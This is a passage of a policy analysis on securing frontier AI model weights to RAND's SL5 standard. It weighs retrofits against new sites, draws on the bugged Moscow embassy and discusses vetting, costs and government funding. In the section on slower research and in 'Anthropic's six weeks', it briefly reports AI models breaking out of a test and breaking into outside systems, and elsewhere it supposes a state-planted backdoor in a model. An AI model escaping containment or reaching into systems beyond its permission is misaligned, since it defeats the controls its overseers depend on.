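| Chips | Accelerators that protect weights from a hostile server and from physical tampering | Unsolved on either route |
| Network on one site | A separate, air-gapped network with a cap on outbound data | Operators can add it later |
| Links between distant sites | Encryption that withstands a state | Unsolved on either route |
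| Software | Approved and signed code, with far fewer outside packages | Labs can add it later, but screening for poisoned data is unsolved |
| Staff | Vetting that can catch a spy working for a state | Unsolved on either route |

### A hall that nobody can show is clean

These verdicts assume that the operator knows what is already in the building, and that assumption is the weakest point in the case for retrofits. The leading AI companies' security is roughly equal to SL3, according to the newsletter post *Closing the AI Security Gap*, so their data halls have been exposed to capable states for as long as they have been running. A foreign service that got in two years ago could have altered the firmware of a network switch, hidden a device in a cable tray or copied the building plans, and a better fence would not undo any of that.

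Intruders can stay hidden for a long time. A 2017 RAND study found that a median of five years passed between an attacker discovering a software flaw and an outsider detecting it. AI tools make flaws easier to find, so the gap is probably shorter now. Even a security company can miss an attack, as happened at Kaspersky when attackers used four previously unknown flaws to spy on employees' iPhones.

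From SL3 upward, RAND recommends checking machines frequently against a known good configuration. These checks fail if someone recorded that configuration after an intruder got in. Tampered firmware may also report a false configuration.

An inspection that finds nothing lowers the risk but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 30% chance a state has planted something in an existing data hall, and that a thorough inspection would find it 80% of the time. If the inspectors find nothing, there is still about an 8% chance that something is there. Repeating the same inspection helps less than it seems to, because it will probably miss the same things.

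A new hall also has some risk, because suppliers and builders had access to it. If that risk started at 5%, the same inspection would reduce it to about 1%. The difference between 8% and 1% matters a lot for a model that a rival state badly wants.

### Emptying and refilling the hall

An operator can close most of that gap by removing nearly everything an intruder could have touched. Labs already replace accelerators every few years, and builders have long experience with larger changes. Intelligent CIO's *Modernize and upgrade your legacy data center* (2020) describes projects that rip out a whole data center and build a new one inside the same shell. Other options include placing a ready-made modular unit inside the building or in the car park, often with its own power and cooling. A small sealed unit might suit a Weight Enclave, since the operator could inspect it before it arrived. The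 article is about ordinary upgrades, though, not protection against spies.

An operator who wanted to rebuild a hall for SL5 could work roughly as follows:

1. Move the hall's work elsewhere, and cancel every account, key and maintenance connection that belonged to it.
2. Take out the racks, cables, switches, sensors, door controllers and cooling equipment, down to the concrete.
3. Search the empty shell, which is much easier than searching a full hall.
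4. Build a new shielded enclosure inside the old walls.
5. Bring in inspected hardware, and load only software that staff have reviewed.

The fourth step deals with much of what the search might miss. A listening device in the old concrete would be outside the shielding, where it could pick up very little. A device that drew power or sent signals through a shared pipe or cable could still be dangerous, which is another reason to replace those pipes and cables.

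The rebuilt hall would still have the same neighbors, substation and guards. A foreign intelligence service that had copied the plans or recruited a technician would also keep what it had learned, even if the operator changed the layout and reassigned people.

Most data centers have to stay online during an upgrade, so the operator needs spare capacity before it can empty a hall to rebuild it. An operator with a dozen halls can rebuild them one at a time, but a lab that rents a single hall may have nowhere to run its work in the meantime.

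### The bugged embassy in Moscow

The United States faced a similar choice with its embassy in Moscow. In 1972, it agreed with the Soviet Union that each country would build a new embassy in the other's capital. The host country would supply the materials and labor for the foundations and structure, according to the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *About the Embassy*. Work on the American embassy began in 1979.

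The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) concluded that Soviet intelligence's bugging of the new US embassy was the most massive and skillful in history. The committee compared the site with the new Soviet embassy in Washington, where about 30 Soviet staff supervised an average of 100 American workers and the builders poured all the concrete on site. In Moscow, 20 to 30 members of the US Navy's construction force watched 600 to 800 Soviet laborers, or one for every 20 to 40, and Soviet workers made the concrete parts elsewhere with no American supervision.

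The Americans made other mistakes that a careful data center builder could repeat. Their blueprints named nearly every office, which showed the Soviets which rooms were sensitive. They prioritized building quickly over inspecting materials. Their cameras and perimeter sensors soon stopped working after "mishaps".

The committee found that there were clear warnings as early as 1979 and that US intelligence had signs of extensive bugging by 1982. But construction continued until August 1985, when the United States locked the Soviet workers out. American specialists then searched the unfinished building around the clock and found devices throughout it.

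Finding the devices didn't make the new embassy safe. Senator William Cohen, the committee's vice-chairman, said experts would need two to five years just to determine whether they could neutralize the devices, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *SPYING. Panel*. The committee believed that "a significant level of doubt will always exist" and recommended demolishing the building. It also recommended keeping staff in the old embassy for the long term, with structural and security changes, even though that building had known security problems.

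By then, the project had cost far more than planned. The State Department had estimated $75 million to $100 million for the whole complex, and Congress had appropriated $192 million, according to *Overseas Construction* (1987) by GAO, Congress's auditing agency.

President Reagan also decided in favor of demolition in October 1988, as the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1988) noted in a letter to the secretary of state. The next administration reviewed the question and reached much the same answer in late 1989, but Congress wouldn't pay for it. Representative Hyde (1990), the senior Republican on the House Intelligence Committee, set out the options and their estimated costs in *Embassy Moscow*.

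| Option | Estimated cost | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the top three floors | $202 million | The lower floors would still contain devices |
| Replace the top five floors | $225 million | The same, for fewer floors |
| Demolish the building down to its foundation and rebuild | $270 million | Expensive, and the old foundation might also contain devices |
| Finish the building for ordinary work and add a secure annex | $320–350 million | The most expensive, and a site for the annex could take years to negotiate |

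Most of the $270 million was for security, according to GAO's *U.S. Embassy, Moscow* (1990). GAO estimated that delays and higher inflation had already added about $13 million.

Hyde opposed leaving devices on the floors meant for ordinary work because staff there would let slip details of their colleagues' schedules, quarrels and personal weaknesses, which would help the KGB choose whom to recruit. Hyde also doubted that searchers had found every device, since devices can work on several physical principles and an adversary might let the other side find a few so that it stops looking. Microphones that the Americans had recently removed from their consulate in Leningrad still worked after what appeared to be decades.

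The government eventually chose something close to the cheapest option. Congress appropriated $240 million in the 1992 and 1993 budgets, and a new agreement with Russia in June 1992 allowed Americans to do the construction with American materials. Architects and contractors with Top Secret clearances removed the top of the eight-story building down to the sixth-floor slab, then added four new floors and a penthouse. The fifth floor became a transition to the controlled area above. Demolition began in January 1997, and the State Department approved the building for use on May 5, 2000, nearly 15 years after work had stopped.

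A lab can't assume that a new building is free of hidden devices. The embassy's builders worked for the adversary, and an American campus's builders are unlikely to. But a campus needs parts from many countries, and hundreds of workers from dozens of subcontractors are hard to supervise. The safest response is probably to spend heavily on supervision during construction, because searching the finished building is slower and less reliable.

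The rebuilding also supports the case for a secure core inside an older structure. Officials accepted that the lower floors might never be free of listening devices, kept sensitive work above them and still accredited the building. They controlled the materials, design and workforce for the new part, and an AI company could do the same when it rebuilds a hall. But the embassy is more relevant to a lab's offices than to its data halls, because hidden microphones threaten ideas much more than model weights.

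The old embassy shows how a cheaper retrofit can lose security funding. In 1984, investigators discovered that the Soviets had bugged its typewriters. The State Department responded with stricter rules for buying, storing, transporting, installing and repairing office equipment, much like the rules the SL5 draft sets for servers. It also spent $35 million renovating the building. According to Hyde, when that work ran over budget, the department cut the share meant for counterintelligence improvements such as secure conference rooms. A lab that upgrades a hall's power, cooling and security at the same time could easily make a similar cut.

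Hyde argued that nobody could guarantee that an embassy, even a completely rebuilt one, contained no devices or would stay secure. He said the aim was to make an attack much riskier and more expensive. The same standard seems right for both old and new data halls.

### New sites have the same unsolved problems

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It didn't think off-the-shelf products and standard practices could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Companies would first have to develop many of the measures it listed, and would probably need help from the national security community. But RAND left measures that needed new research or might not be feasible off its list. SL5 was therefore out of reach mostly because nobody had yet done the engineering work, little of which involved constructing buildings.

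Even a company that did everything on the list could make only a modest claim about its security. RAND describes an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations, which is weaker wording than the "likely" in its definition of SL4.

Some of the engineering work has begun. The SL5 team is building mock SL5 data centers with AI labs, according to MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. The Institute for Security and Technology also plans to prototype security measures for whole clusters and to propose joint research with government agencies such as DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. RAND claims that operators could build its inference-only facility today, but running that facility would be much simpler than running an AI company.

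**Vetting staff.** Staff may be the weakest part of any SL5 site. The draft sorts every position at a company into one of five sensitivity levels, based on its access to protected models and critical systems.

| Sensitivity level | Main checks and obligations |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Ordinary company access, with basic checks, a standard confidentiality agreement and new screening every 18 months |
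| SenL-2 | The same type of agreement, with periodic criminal-record checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Employees also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Investigators interview the employee and references, and the employee gives notice of travel |
| SenL-5 | Custodians of the weights, who accept intensive monitoring, restrictions after leaving and new screening every 13 months |

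Everyone fills in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the form for US security clearances. A company can check the answers only against sources that private firms may lawfully use, so it can't search intelligence files to see whether an applicant's old friend works for a foreign service. Thiergart and colleagues call the system the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances, but doubt it is enough. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, arrangements to share information with the government, or new laws.

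Local law may also weaken the monitoring. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues leaves open whether companies can monitor staff closely enough under the privacy laws of Illinois and California, where much of the industry is based. It also leaves open how to vet people who aren't US citizens or who work in offices abroad.

A bribe would be just as tempting at a new site as at an existing one. A top-priority operation may have a budget of up to $1 billion, and it could offer ten employees $10 million each for a tenth of that. Two-person rules make a single bribe less useful, and frequent screening might reveal sudden wealth.

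**Links between distant sites.** New buildings also wouldn't settle the doubts raised in the draft about long-distance links. The National Security Agency certifies encryption devices, called Type 1, for the government and its contractors, and these are better than what a private company can normally get. The draft requires private companies to use devices validated to a lower public standard, but notes that Type 1 equipment may be preferable if the government cooperates. If the devices shut the link down when they fail, the lab also needs backups that are just as secure. A lab could avoid most of these problems by putting everything on one campus, but only if its researchers agreed to work there.

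Spy agencies have cleared staff, accredited rooms and isolated networks, and they still lose secrets. In 2017, the Vault 7 leak exposed CIA tools for hacking phones, computers, routers and web browsers. A jury later convicted a former CIA software engineer of the leak. He had passed the kind of government vetting that a lab can't do itself.

The National Security Agency has lost control of its tools as well. It discovered the flaw behind an exploit called EternalBlue years before the public learned of it. After the exploit leaked, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, malware that infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. Chinese hacking groups also used the agency's exploits years before anyone reported them publicly. They didn't necessarily break into a classified network to get them, since a state can sometimes copy a tool used against its own computers.

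Insiders can compromise a secure building too. In December 1986, Sergeant Clayton Lonetree, a Marine guard at the old embassy in Moscow, admitted helping the KGB get classified material. The Senate committee noted that the alarm system depended on a single guard at the main post, so the Soviets needed to compromise very few people to get into the whole embassy. The SL5 draft's rule that two people must always be present in a Red Zone is meant to prevent this, although a patient adversary could try to recruit both.

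Vetting also gives attackers a new target. RAND calls the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management the largest in the history of federal data. The stolen records included completed SF-86 forms, which list the relatives, debts and foreign contacts of people with clearances. A lab that collected a Private SF-86 from every employee would hold similar files on its staff and have to protect them almost as carefully as the model weights.

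## Which route is ready in time, and who pays?

A lab needs protection from top-priority operations before a rival state wants its models badly enough to mount one, and the labs expect that to happen soon. OpenAI's date for automated researchers is 2028. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI may be only one or two years from building its next generation without human help. Thiergart and colleagues cited that forecast in March 2026, which would put this milestone in 2027 or early 2028. They aim to make SL5 possible in 2028 or 2029, so it could arrive a year or more late even if they meet that target.

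### How fast the models are moving

The best outside evidence on these forecasts is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance.

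The estimate is rough. Lorica reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the team analyzed the benchmarks, and a figure of 1.4 when it included other labs' models. Most of the tasks had clear answers, which research questions often lack. Outsiders also can't check the work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

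Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasizes that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace of AI R&D from increasing further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold that is met when AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. The company first told investors that it might "imminently meet" this threshold. In November it amended its filing to say it had met it, because of what it expects from future models.

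For someone planning a building, the pace of AI progress matters more than the exact date. If models improve at twice the old rate, they will improve as much during a 30-month construction project as they previously would have in five years. At 1.4 times the old rate, the equivalent is three and a half years. The builder therefore has to choose walls and power supplies for models several generations ahead of the ones that justified the project.

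### How long the routes take

Dates that Epoch AI compiled from satellite images and permits give a rough idea of how long construction takes. Anthropic's campus at New Carlisle took about 16 months from the first land clearing to the first running computers, and Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin took 33. Converting an old factory into Colossus 1 took about four months. These times leave out the earlier months spent finding land, power and partners, and none of the builders was trying to meet anything like SL5.

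Getting power to a new campus could take longer than constructing its buildings. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wrote in early 2025 that a new transmission line takes ten years on average and that the world's largest maker of gas turbines was reportedly sold out beyond 2030. Companies have since found ways around these delays, including building their own gas plants, but power is still a reason to prefer a working hall, because rebuilding its interior doesn't require a new grid connection.

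Published estimates of how long SL5 as a whole would take differ. Nevo planned a national program lasting two to three years. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and development. Neither estimate comes from a completed project, and the SL5 Task Force's date of 2028 or 2029 is a target rather than a forecast.

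### A lab that decides in January 2027

Suppose a lab with several ordinary data halls decides in January 2027 to protect its most capable models against the strongest states. Nobody has published a schedule for this, so the example depends on some assumptions:

- **New site.** The lab takes six months to choose land and finish the design. Construction takes between 16 and 33 months, like New Carlisle and Fairwater. Inspecting the hardware and testing the defenses takes another six months. The site opens between May 2029 and October 2030.
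- **Retrofit.** Engineers start on software, access and office controls immediately and finish most of them within a year. Meanwhile the lab spends six months designing a rebuilt hall and finding somewhere else to run its work, then 18 months emptying, stripping, shielding and refilling the hall. It reopens in January 2029.
- **Secure core.** The lab puts a small facility that only runs finished models inside an existing shell. Design and prototyping take nine months, and construction and testing take nine more. It opens in July 2028.

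Leading firms estimate that tamper-resistant chips take 18 months to four years to develop, so chips ordered in January 2027 could arrive any time from mid-2028 to 2031. Until then, all three routes depend on guards and inspections.

| Route | Protected by the end of 2027 | By the end of 2028 | By the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New site | Nothing | Nothing | New models trained there since May, or nothing if construction was slow |
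| Retrofit | All existing models and some research ideas, to about SL3 | The same, with some SL4 controls | Also new models trained in the rebuilt hall, with much stronger physical protection |
| Secure core | Nothing | Finished models that run only there | More of the same, but models are still exposed while the lab trains them elsewhere |

Only the retrofit provides any protection in 2027, but SL3 won't stop the attackers the lab is worried about. On these assumptions, a lab that starts in January has no defense against a top-priority state operation for at least 18 months, whichever route it takes.

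The secure core comes next, but a thief could copy a model before it is moved there. If training takes three months and researchers study the result for another two, the weights spend five months in ordinary halls. A core would still be useful when a lab discovers after training that a model is more dangerous than expected. Nevo suggests using small secure sites as "emergency" facilities for this purpose, though the lab would be gambling that nobody had already stolen the model.

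The retrofit dates are the least certain. Rebuilding the top floors of the American embassy in Moscow took 40 months from the start of demolition to approval. If the hall took as long, it would open in November 2030, later than the slowest new site. A data hall has fewer rooms, and builders wouldn't have to work around diplomats, but a project that has to satisfy security inspectors can easily take twice as long as one that doesn't.

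A new site looks better if the lab has already started building. A lab with an undeveloped phase of an existing campus could skip the search for land. If it also had most of a secure design ready, it might open a protected hall around the end of 2028. This is a good reason to pay for the slow parts early, because a lab that had done so could make the six-month switch and wait until 2028 to decide. A lab that starts in 2027 doesn't have that option yet.

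The routes can run at the same time, though they would compete for the same security engineers.

### What security adds to the price of a building

The only published figure for a full-scale SL5 site is Nevo's very broad estimate that building government-owned SL5 facilities would take "tens of billions" of dollars. Ordinary AI campuses cost about as much. According to IFP, a data center built with NVIDIA's H100 chips cost about $45,000 per chip, including the building. At that price, a campus with the computing power of 800,000 H100s, roughly the size of New Carlisle, would cost $36 billion. The real figure is probably lower because newer chips do more work per dollar, but most of the cost in either case is for computers.

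Labs need to know how much security adds to the cost, but there seems to be no published estimate. IAPS's *After Mythos* recommends a small secure inference pilot partly to find out what advanced protection would cost. Nevo similarly wants the government to study how feasible an SL5 data center is, and to assess existing government and commercial facilities for retrofit potential. They probably wouldn't need to propose this if good figures were available.

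### Idle chips

Equipment still costs money while it sits idle during a rebuild. Spread over four years, IFP's $45,000 per chip comes to $11,250 a year. The owner of a hall with 100,000 chips loses about $3 million for each day it is idle. Over the 18-month rebuild in the example, that would total $1.7 billion, more than a third of the hall's original cost. Turning the chips off saves very little, because electricity costs only about 5% as much as the equipment.

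The shielding could be cheap by comparison. MIRI expects its retrofit design to cost less than 1% of a cluster, which would be under $45 million for this hall. If that estimate is roughly right, a lab should be willing to pay a lot for faster construction, since finishing a month early saves about $94 million.

The lab can also avoid most of the cost by doing the work when its chips are four years old and due for replacement, because they have little value left to lose. It could move newer chips to another hall, if it had one with enough spare power. If a lab rents its computing, its landlord may charge rent during the work or give the hall to another customer.

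### Slower research

Labs probably worry most about slower research, which is also the hardest effect to estimate because nobody has measured how much an air gap would slow a frontier lab. The only real evidence comes from short interruptions. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after its models broke out of a test in the summer of 2026. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents involving its own models, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*.

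Labs accepted these pauses after something had gone wrong, which is easier than accepting a permanent slowdown. A lab that works 20% more slowly for a year ends it 2.4 months behind where it would have been. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a delay of that size could take a lab from first to third without it making any mistakes.

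AI research agents could change this calculation in both directions. If AI speeds up research, each month of delay means more lost progress. But agents that already work inside the isolated network can do so without internet access or video calls, and can submit corrected code for review at any hour. Thiergart and colleagues also expect labs to make more money by using a model internally than by selling access to it, which would reduce the revenue lost to isolation. A lab close to automating its research might therefore find SL5 much more tolerable than a lab today would.

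### Anthropic's six weeks

In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that the delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. It was not a response to any incident. Amodei might extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

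Amodei called the delay "very substantial", which is accurate in a race this close. The time lost is the same as from working about 12% more slowly for a year. The delay is also the clearest case so far of a leading lab postponing a new model partly to protect its weights.

Six weeks is far too short to build a new facility, but it fits the kind of hardening that labs have done quickly before. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), for example, describes changes the company made within about a month of disclosing that its models had broken into outside systems. The delay therefore supports the retrofit route, at least as a first step. It doesn't show whether Anthropic would accept a year of slower research in a sealed building.

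Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up much. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining one set of models and would use the time and chips to train them further, which it needed to do anyway. Another replied that announcing a fake pause so publicly would be egregious, and that somebody inside would probably expose it. Both could be partly right, since a company can choose a convenient moment for a real sacrifice. Outsiders would need to see Anthropic's original training schedule to know how much it gave up.

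### Why companies might spend too little

Like IAPS, Nevo thinks companies will spend too little on security because they bear only part of the harm from a breach. For instance, if a foreign state hides a backdoor in a model to use in wartime, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Competition makes this worse, because a lab that spends heavily on security will fall behind rivals that don't. IFP also calls this a market failure, and adds that private companies generally lack the expertise to stop the best state hackers without help from intelligence agencies.

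Isolation can benefit the country without benefiting the lab. IAPS puts Chinese AI about seven to eight months behind the American frontier. Suppose that the theft of an American model would erase an eight-month lead, and that isolation slows the lab by 20%, or 2.4 months a year. Isolation then benefits the country if it cuts the yearly chance of theft by more than 30 percentage points. But the thief is unlikely to take many of the lab's customers. If the theft hurts the lab only as much as losing two months to its competitors would, isolation hurts the lab more than the theft, even if it is certain to prevent it.

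All the numbers except the lead are invented. Stolen weights probably wouldn't close the whole gap, since the thief would still need chips and engineers. If they closed only three months of it, isolation would have to cut the risk by 80 percentage points to be worthwhile for the country. The lab's incentive could also be stronger than this, because a major theft would damage its reputation and might bring regulation. The argument for public intervention is therefore strongest for models that a state could use immediately, such as ones that can do AI research or find serious software flaws.

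Government money can pay for walls and chips, but it doesn't stop rivals from moving ahead while a lab works in isolation. Preventing that requires the same rules for everyone. Amodei wants legislation that would, among other things, limit how quickly companies can use AI to improve AI. Each lab would then lose less ground by spending time on security, because its competitors would have to slow down too. OpenAI expects AI-accelerated research to increase competitive pressure among developers and nations, but a domestic rule would not reduce the pressure from abroad.

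### Permits in exchange for security

IFP proposed in early 2025 that companies should pay for security and the government should help them get electricity. It wants the government to set up Special Compute Zones, where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. Officials would choose places where building is relatively easy, such as federal land, existing nuclear sites and coal plants that are about to close. The government would speed up permits and help finance new power plants, and the companies would commit to protecting their models from foreign states.

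The plan relies on how badly AI companies want electricity. Because electricity is a small part of their costs and their chips lose value every day, they would accept considerable obligations to connect a new cluster a year sooner. A company that agreed to strong security would also gain an advantage over its competitors rather than fall behind them.

Most of the legal tools already exist. IFP suggests using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industry for national defense, to move AI projects to the front of the queue for gas turbines and transformers. The government could also require better security as a condition of loans made under the act. Agencies could shorten environmental reviews by using emergency provisions and exemptions in environmental law.

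The bargain covers only new sites. A lab would get nothing for hardening the data centers where its models run today, although thieves would target those for at least the next two years. The government has also lost some of its leverage, because it has already offered federal land for data centers without requiring security anywhere near SL5, and companies that have found their own power don't need to bargain for it. The plan could still work for later campuses, whose developers will want permits they don't yet have.

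### The national program

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes that the government pay directly for much more of the work. The White House would coordinate the Defense, Energy and Commerce Departments and the intelligence agencies. Much of the early spending would go to research that no single lab has reason to fund, such as tools for rewriting insecure software automatically. Agencies would also share anti-tamper technology that the government has been reluctant to release, which could help add security features that AI chips lack.

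Several parts of the program would help existing sites as much as new ones. Government hackers would attack important AI systems every quarter, using previously unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and real employees' passwords. Commercial testers can't fully imitate a state, so these exercises would show labs how secure they are better than a self-assessment would. Nevo also wants the government to develop better vetting for staff with access to sensitive systems. This may require exceptions to employment law, which have a precedent in the nuclear industry.

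For facilities, the program would begin with the feasibility study and then build small pilot sites that only run models. If those worked, the government would build full-scale SL5 sites that it owned but operated in partnership with companies, as it does with the Energy Department's national laboratories.

Testing small sites before spending tens of billions is sensible, but it takes time. If the study and pilots took 18 months and construction took as long as it did for the commercial campuses, the first large site would open about three to four years after the program began. That is too late for a model that automates research in 2028. Government clients could run sensitive work on the pilot sites while the larger ones were under construction.

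### How much control comes with the money

*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, Just Security, November 30, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility, not a business decision left to companies. A similar article in War on the Rocks (2025) compares advanced AI labs to private nuclear facilities or bioweapons labs and argues that disclosure rules are nowhere near enough for them. If that comparison is right, a lab shouldn't be able to opt out of protection because it's expensive.

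For now, the government mostly leaves the choice to the companies. In June 2026 the White House directed national security agencies to partner with "willing" private companies to protect AI from theft, according to the America First Policy Institute. IAPS wants the National Security Agency to offer voluntary threat detection to AI developers and data centers. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies hadn't kept up with Chinese efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

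The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, warned in October against overregulating AI and called for closer collaboration with industry (Starks 2026, *National cyber director*). The SL5 draft still has important open questions about shielding and long-distance links, so if officials wrote security rules too early, a company could spend a billion dollars meeting a requirement that the next version drops.

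Building competent oversight would also take time and public money. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized OpenAI's proposals for federal AI rules because they cover how federal law should override state law in much more detail than measurement methods, thresholds and the bodies that would assess companies. Policymakers would have to create most of those. Security rules would need the same things, including inspectors who understand both classified buildings and AI clusters, and there are probably few of them.

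Security is also a heavier burden for small labs, because a guard force, a shielded hall and a vetting office cost them nearly as much as they cost a large lab. A rule that applied to everyone would therefore favor the biggest companies. Special Compute Zones favor them even more, because a 5-gigawatt cluster would probably contain several million chips and, at IFP's price per chip, cost well over $100 billion. Smaller developers could share a secure site, or the rules could apply only to models above some level of capability. A lab that could train such a model could presumably afford at least some protection for it.

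The most serious objection is that a lab that depends on the government for its buildings, staff clearances and electricity will find it hard to refuse officials' requests that have nothing to do with security. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes a growing conflict between security officials who find widely available AI intolerable and people who think the likely government response is almost as bad. American officials have already considered restricting open-source models and have given intelligence agencies more influence over AI policy.

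Some evidence suggests that officials would use this leverage. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The Pentagon could do that without owning any data centers, so refusing federal security money wouldn't make a lab independent. But if the government owned the building, it could also decide who enters and which models run there.

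Some kinds of government help give the government more control over a lab than others. Funding for better chips, shared anti-tamper technology and quarterly attack exercises can improve security without giving an agency any say over what a lab trains. Clearances give the government a say over whom the lab employs, and a government-owned campus gives it the most control. Funding also affects who decides when to switch SL5 on. A lab that paid for its own preparations could decide for itself when the threat justified slower research, though it would have strong commercial reasons to wait too long. If taxpayers had spent tens of billions on the preparations, officials would expect to make that decision, and they might time it to suit a military deadline or a trade dispute.
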